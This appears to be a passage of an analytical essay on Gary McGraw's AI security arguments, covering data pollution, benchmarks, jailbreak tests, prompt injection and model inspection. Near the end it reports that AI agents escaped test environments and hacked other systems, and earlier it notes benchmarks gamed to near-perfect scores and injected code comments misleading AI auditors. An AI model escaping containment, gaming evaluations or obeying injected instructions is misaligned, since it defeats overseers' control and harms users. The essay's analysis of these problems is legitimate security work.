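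McGraw's bell curve is therefore a better image than his guitar feedback. Feedback suggests a runaway process, which the experiments produced mainly when researchers discarded the real data. A company that retains its old data and keeps adding human text should avoid runaway degradation, but it may still lose rare knowledge without noticing.

### Data feudalism

Old, clean data become more valuable if the web fills with machine output. Shumailov and colleagues say their results suggest a "first mover advantage" for companies that scraped the web early. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, in the *Harvard JOLT Digest*, examines which laws could give others access to such data. McGraw had already linked the two problems, polluted data and unequal access to clean data, under the name "data feudalism".

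In *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off* (Lawfare, 10 July 2024), McGraw, Figueroa and the veteran security researcher Dan Geer compare the internet to a wilderness that anyone could use and that its first settlers are now fencing with barbed wire. AI companies shared large datasets freely until ChatGPT became popular. Then platforms such as X restricted access, and publishers such as the *New York Times* began to demand payment. As data become scarce, their price rises, which protects the companies that collected them early. The people who wrote the posts on these platforms get little say, and the article describes their consent as coerced.

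The authors quote a definition of data feudalism from ChatGPT and reject it as "not quite" right, because in their analogy data are land. Later they state their own conclusion in almost the same words as ChatGPT's definition, which is odd in an article that warns against feeding model output back into the web.

Their argument also depends on how much a model costs, since fences matter less if newcomers can afford to buy their way in. McGraw's figures vary:

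| Where | Size of model | Training data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGraw and Farrow, on GPT-4 | 1.4 trillion parameters | 1.4 trillion data points | $63 million, later "over a hundred million" for a model |
| Decipher, on current models | 1.7 trillion connections | 14 trillion examples | Not given |
| McGraw and colleagues, on leading models | Trillions of parameters | Trillions to tens of trillions of data points | About $100 million |

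Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, including the strengths of its connections, and are counted separately from the text it reads. The Farrow interview gives 1.4 trillion for both. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives neither figure, and McGraw said he got his by "fishing around a lot". The number matches the 1.4 trillion tokens that Gerstgrasser and colleagues give for the first Llama model, so he may have attributed that model's figure to GPT-4. They give 15 trillion for Llama 3, which makes the amount of data he mentioned to Decipher plausible.

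He made a clearer mistake when Farrow mentioned a model with 70 billion parameters that took 1.7 million GPU hours to train. McGraw said it was Google's PaLM 2, but Meta's Llama 2 paper gives those figures for the largest Llama 2 model. The Lawfare article also lists PaLM and Chinchilla as datasets, although both are models. Even with these corrections, a small company could not afford to train a leading model, whether the cost was $63 million or $100 million.

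Investors can afford it, however. In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, Abbott and Marar list start-ups that had raised hundreds of millions of dollars by March 2024, including Mistral with $553 million. Writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, they argue that data are an ordinary business cost. A newcomer can scrape the web, use open datasets, buy licences or generate synthetic data, and data owners have good reason to sell to both large and small customers. GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals in September 2023, but by November 2024 seventeen laboratories had produced models that beat it.

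That is strong evidence that the early restrictions on data did not keep everyone out, and it counts against the idea that pollution was quickly ruining new models. It is weaker evidence about a company starting now, because many of those laboratories may have collected their data before the restrictions took effect. The market is also more concentrated than the number of laboratories suggests. By Abbott and Marar's own figures, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, both based on OpenAI's GPT models, still had 73.9% of chatbot use in December 2025.

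The two sides also define "barrier" differently. Abbott and Marar count a cost as a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than government intervention would. McGraw and his co-authors also care about writers' consent and buyers who cannot see what they are buying. Competition among seventeen laboratories could lower prices without solving either problem.

Both articles describe smaller, specialised models as promising. McGraw and colleagues argue that a model that can handle almost anything can also go wrong in more ways, and that many users do not need such breadth. They point to medical pathology, where experts have improved models by choosing the data carefully, and to social scientists who got more reliable results from small fine-tuned models than from general ones. Abbott and Marar likewise think having the right data will matter more than having the most data.

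In 2024 McGraw was still unsure how small a useful model could be. When Farrow suggested training a language model on all of Virginia's law, McGraw called that a "data puddle" and said puddles don't work. A law firm could instead fine-tune an existing model on Virginia cases, but by McGraw's argument it would inherit the risks in the vendor's black box. To avoid those risks, the firm would need a small model trained from scratch on data it could inspect.

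## The case against a security score for AI, 2026

In 2026 McGraw argued that nobody can supply a number that shows how secure an AI model is. A lender that cannot inspect a vendor's model might accept such a number instead. McGraw raised the problem in March on his revived podcast and in April at a meeting of AI security specialists near Washington. On 13 May he and BIML published the report *No Security Meter for AI*. He also discussed the research with Dennis Fisher of Decipher in *AI Has a Security Measurement Problem*, and Purdue University scheduled him to speak about it on 11 November.

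The argument extends one from McGraw's software years, when he called bug-finding tools "badness-o-meters" because they can show that a program is bad, but a reading of zero means almost nothing. On the *Silver Bullet Security Podcast*, he told Gadi Evron, the founder of an AI security company, that today's model evaluations and red teaming reports are just fancier badness-o-meters. Evron doubted that anyone would ever build a real security meter, but thought a badness-o-meter might still help executives who have to act quickly. If a test shows that the lender's chatbot reveals customers' records, the lender knows that the chatbot is insecure.

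### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, used to compare models. Publishing one can spoil it, because the tasks and answers may end up in the training data of later models. The blockchain software auditor OpenZeppelin (2026) examined this problem in EVMBench, a security benchmark built on 120 known vulnerabilities. A model trained on the public audit report for a vulnerability may just reproduce what the report says.

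Suppose a model can find 40% of the vulnerabilities in code it has never seen, but has memorised the reports on half of the 120 vulnerabilities in the test. It will find those 60 and 24 of the other 60, and score 70%. Designers can reduce this effect by keeping some tasks secret or writing new ones, so leakage is a reason to distrust old public benchmarks, not all measurement.

Even an accurate EVMBench score would not show the lender whether a model is secure. Goldman (2026), in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*, reports McGraw's point that benchmarks tend to measure how well AI systems perform security tasks, not how secure the systems are. A model might find a security flaw in the lender's website and still give a customer's file to a stranger who words the request the right way.

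Some benchmarks do test resistance to attack. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, has one for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. It measures how often a system avoids unacceptable answers in normal use and under attack, and MLCommons calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". A system that falls from 95% to 75% has a gap of 20 points, while one that falls from 60% to 58% has a gap of only 2, although it behaves worse in both conditions. A buyer therefore needs the two rates as well as the gap. The test also uses publicly known attacks, so a good result, like a zero on a badness-o-meter, doesn't show that a system is secure. But MLCommons describes its benchmark as an instrument for continuous improvement and "not as a final score", so it doesn't claim to have the meter that McGraw says is impossible.

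McGraw's most durable point is that security is a property of a whole system. The lender could use the same model in two systems, one that answers questions about opening hours and one that reads customers' emails and moves their money. If an attacker hides an instruction in a message, the first system may give a silly answer, while the second may empty an account. The model's score is the same in both cases, and better test questions would not change that. The lender could get a more useful result by attacking each complete system, but that result would apply only to that system as it was on the day of the test.

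Apostol Vassilev, who supervises AI security research at the US standards agency NIST, also thinks that one round of testing is not enough to trust a system. According to Goldman, he told the Washington group that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Companies therefore have to keep updating their defences, look for new attacks themselves and prepare to recover from the ones that succeed. In 2024 McGraw had accused NIST of believing that a system is secure if the known attacks fail against it, which is nearly the opposite of Vassilev's view. Vassilev's routine resembles "penetrate and patch", but he expects some attacks to get through and wants to limit the harm they do.

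McGraw's own evidence for calling AI benchmarks "fundamentally broken" is less specific to security. In announcing the report, he cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could yield near-perfect scores without a single completed task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the same for nine of ten benchmarks in a later Berkeley paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, though they also repaired several. These benchmarks cover work such as programming and using websites, so the finding is a good reason to doubt claims about what agents can do, but it isn't direct evidence about tests of how well they resist attack.

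Vague definitions may be harder to repair. Quinn's *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks* describes a study in which the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities examined more than 440 benchmarks and found that most relied on vague definitions. If two laboratories define "secure" differently, even precise scores won't show which has the more secure model.

A week after the report appeared, Schneier (2026) endorsed it in *On AI Security*, a blog post that reprinted its summary under the words "Good report". He gave no reasons, so his endorsement adds his reputation to the argument but no new evidence.

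### A record of good practice

Instead of a score, McGraw wants companies to clean up their "WHAT piles", the data their models learn from, and to adopt good assurance processes. Cleaner data would help a lender that trains its own model, but one that rents a model can clean only the material it adds. Clean training data also would not stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads after training, such as an email.

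For the processes, McGraw looks to BSIMM, the study that records what firms do about software security. He says that over thirty years the field moved from penetration testing to code review and design analysis, and then to records of this kind. He compares AI security now to software security in 1998, likening prompt injection to buffer overflows and red teaming to penetration testing. The first BSIMM came out in 2009, so an AI version would be eleven years away if AI security developed at the same pace.

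Counting a firm's security activities does not show that its systems are secure. Black Duck says BSIMM draws on interviews, evidence and comparison with other firms, which can establish what a firm does. Two lenders might both review their data sources, but one rejects suppliers that fail while the other files a signed form and uses them anyway. A record of activities could credit both. To find out which activities work, researchers would have to follow firms for years and compare what they did with what later went wrong. They would also have to account for how often each firm is attacked, since banks, for instance, may do more about security because criminals target them more.

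McGraw has long insisted that BSIMM reports what firms do without telling them what to do, and he repeated this on his podcast in May, but in the summary of the new report he calls it a de facto standard. A study can become a standard if enough buyers ask their suppliers how they compare. Suppliers then have a reason to perform the listed activities as cheaply as possible, which is much the same problem as a company tuning its model to a benchmark.

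A record of practice is still useful alongside tests. A lender that knows where its data came from has a place to start investigating when its model goes wrong, even if the cause is an attack that no tester imagined. McGraw doesn't present the record as proof of security, and he warns that "we still don't get a security meter" whatever companies do.

On episode 156 of the *Silver Bullet Security Podcast*, McGraw asked Phil Venables whether there was enough stable data for an AI version of BSIMM. Venables, who ran information security at Goldman Sachs and later at Google Cloud, had helped with the original. He thought the industry was "on the cusp" of being able to build one and suggested BIML as a place to start. He pointed to published guidance, such as Google's Secure AI Framework, and said some organisations were applying it well.

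"Maybe," McGraw replied. He wanted to know who inside a company does the work. Venables said banks divide it among security, compliance, legal and the teams that check their risk models, and that few other companies are so well organised. An early AI BSIMM might therefore mainly describe what banks do. A small software firm comparing itself with those banks could see that it lacks a model validation team but still not know whether it needs one.

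Venables also said such a study could cover the software's life cycle, data governance, operational controls such as circuit breakers, the permissions given to applications and agents, and continuous testing. Continuous testing differs most from the practice for ordinary software, which developers mostly test when they change it. Venables said an AI system's behaviour can drift, so its owners have to keep testing it in use.

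### The revived podcast

On 2 March, McGraw (2026) announced in *Silver Bullet Security Podcast 154* that the podcast was returning after more than seven years. He said it would now deal with problems "that traditional software security can't touch". Yet ten weeks later, his report recommended following the path that software security took. These positions are consistent only if software security's methods apply to AI but its list of defects does not.

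McGraw is an opinionated host who often puts his own arguments into his questions. With Evron, he returned to recursive pollution, which he now says leads to "beigeification", a drift towards the average. Evron expected competition to solve the problem, since companies with poor models will lose customers. McGraw answered that bland products often sell very well, citing television. His reply is fair, because companies will lose customers over a loss of rare knowledge only if customers notice it.

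Agents come up in all four episodes from March to June. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run programs or send email. Venables compared today's agents to the early internet, when the way people combined web servers and databases caused more trouble than the components themselves. An agent system combines models, instruction files, stored memories and permissions, and he said nobody had settled on a good way to arrange them. This supports McGraw's case against scoring the model alone.

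McGraw responds that companies need more software architects, who decide how a system's parts fit together. He worries about a salesman who describes an application to an AI tool and gets exactly what he asked for, although any engineer would have rejected the design. Venables partly agreed. He said that engineers who direct agents instead of writing code have become architects almost by definition, but that it was an open question whether they had the training for it, or whether the models were good enough at architecture to help.

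In the April episode of the *Silver Bullet Security Podcast*, Giovanni Vigna, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, predicted that AI tools will eliminate many familiar coding mistakes, leaving applications that do exactly what a foolish design requires. In McGraw's terms, bugs would become rarer and flaws would matter more, which would strengthen his case. McGraw liked the conclusion but said he would believe the familiar mistakes were gone when he saw it.

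### Looking inside models

McGraw's remedy for opaque models is to inspect the numbers inside them. Vigna preferred to read a model's chain of thought, the written steps it produces on the way to an answer. McGraw objected that these steps might be false. Vigna agreed and had no way to check them from outside, so McGraw suggested that people might have to look inside the model.

He returned to the subject in June with Tim Schulz, on episode 157 of the *Silver Bullet Security Podcast*. Schulz is chief executive of Starseer, a model-inspection company that McGraw advises, according to McGraw's website. When Starseer announced McGraw's appointment in February, Schulz credited him with frameworks that "the entire industry now builds upon". Neither man mentions the connection in the episode, though McGraw should have told his listeners.

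Schulz did give some evidence from outside his company. He cited Anthropic's research on linear probes, which are simple detectors trained to recognise one concept in a model's internal activity. According to Schulz, they are cheap and catch misuse much more effectively than filters placed around the model. But a lender that rents a closed model cannot install a probe itself. It would have to persuade the vendor to install one, or run an open-weight model and protect it from tampering. McGraw added that inspection helps attackers too, since someone who can see and alter a model's internal state can make it behave worse.

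The two men disagreed about prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, though security engineers have long tried to keep the two apart. McGraw asked whether some injection would therefore always work. Schulz thought that current tricks would soon stop working and that attackers would need far more skill, though he also expected new kinds of attack. A story Vigna had told in April supports McGraw's side. In a hacking contest Vigna ran, the organisers added comments to a program saying that it had no vulnerability, or that finding one would do terrible harm. The comments had no bearing on the code's security, but AI systems read them along with the code and sometimes missed the vulnerability.

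### Reasoning and hunches

In 2024 McGraw told Farrow that language models do not understand, reason or think. By May 2026 his claim was narrower. He told Venables that a model can predict the next token but "doesn't really have a hunch", never feels that a design is wrong and has no eureka moment in which it connects two distant subjects. He hoped that intuition, inspiration and insight would keep human experts valuable once AI had taken over routine work.

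Venables agreed that people would still need judgement, and added that they would need taste too. But he said he did not know whether a machine that can generate, analyse and score endless possibilities might end up with something better than human intuition.

Six months later there was much more evidence. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's model Claude helped find it, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

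This refutes the claim that language models do not reason, if reasoning means reaching new and correct conclusions through long chains of argument. It also weakens the claim about hunches. A proof checker can reject a bad step but doesn't help choose the next one to try. A proof with 50 decisions and ten plausible options at each would have 10⁵⁰ possible routes, far too many to try one by one. Something has to pick out the promising routes, and we would call that intuition in a mathematician.

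Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore better evidence of Claude's reasoning than of its ability to choose a direction unaided. It also doesn't show whether a model feels anything when an idea works. McGraw could limit his claim to that experience, but it would then no longer support his hope for human experts, because employers need good ideas and have little reason to care whether a eureka moment came with them.

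McGraw also objects to describing models in human-like words. He complained to Evron about people who say "hallucination" when a model is "just plain old being wrong". The proof does not address this complaint, because a model can prove a theorem and still invent a court case. Calling the invention a hallucination wrongly suggests that the model perceived something that was not there, though the word does distinguish invented facts from other mistakes, such as bad arithmetic. McGraw himself uses human-like words in later episodes, where he talks about a model "lying" and about seeing what it is "thinking inside".

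### Panic and publicity

The Washington meeting took place amid alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model that was good at finding unknown software vulnerabilities. McGraw advised calm. "We didn't have to panic when software swamped the world," he told Goldman, recalling when banks realised they had become software companies. He also warned that the story told by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can go beyond the facts, because security people love stories of disaster and rescue.

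Seven weeks earlier, in March, McGraw had been more sympathetic to raising alarm. Evron argued then that the profession had become so wary of spreading fear that companies did not see how fast they had to move. McGraw found "a lot of truth there" and said that in the 1990s he and his colleagues had needed some fear to make Netscape and Microsoft pay attention to holes in Java. Evron's example of OpenClaw also shows a weakness in the comparison with the software boom. Banks had years to discover that they were software companies, but by Evron's account this agent, which he called completely insecure, gained 1.5 million users within a day or two.

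McGraw's advice not to panic still makes sense, but his warning about exaggeration looks weaker now that Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters noted these disclosures in its December 2026 account of a Bloomberg report.
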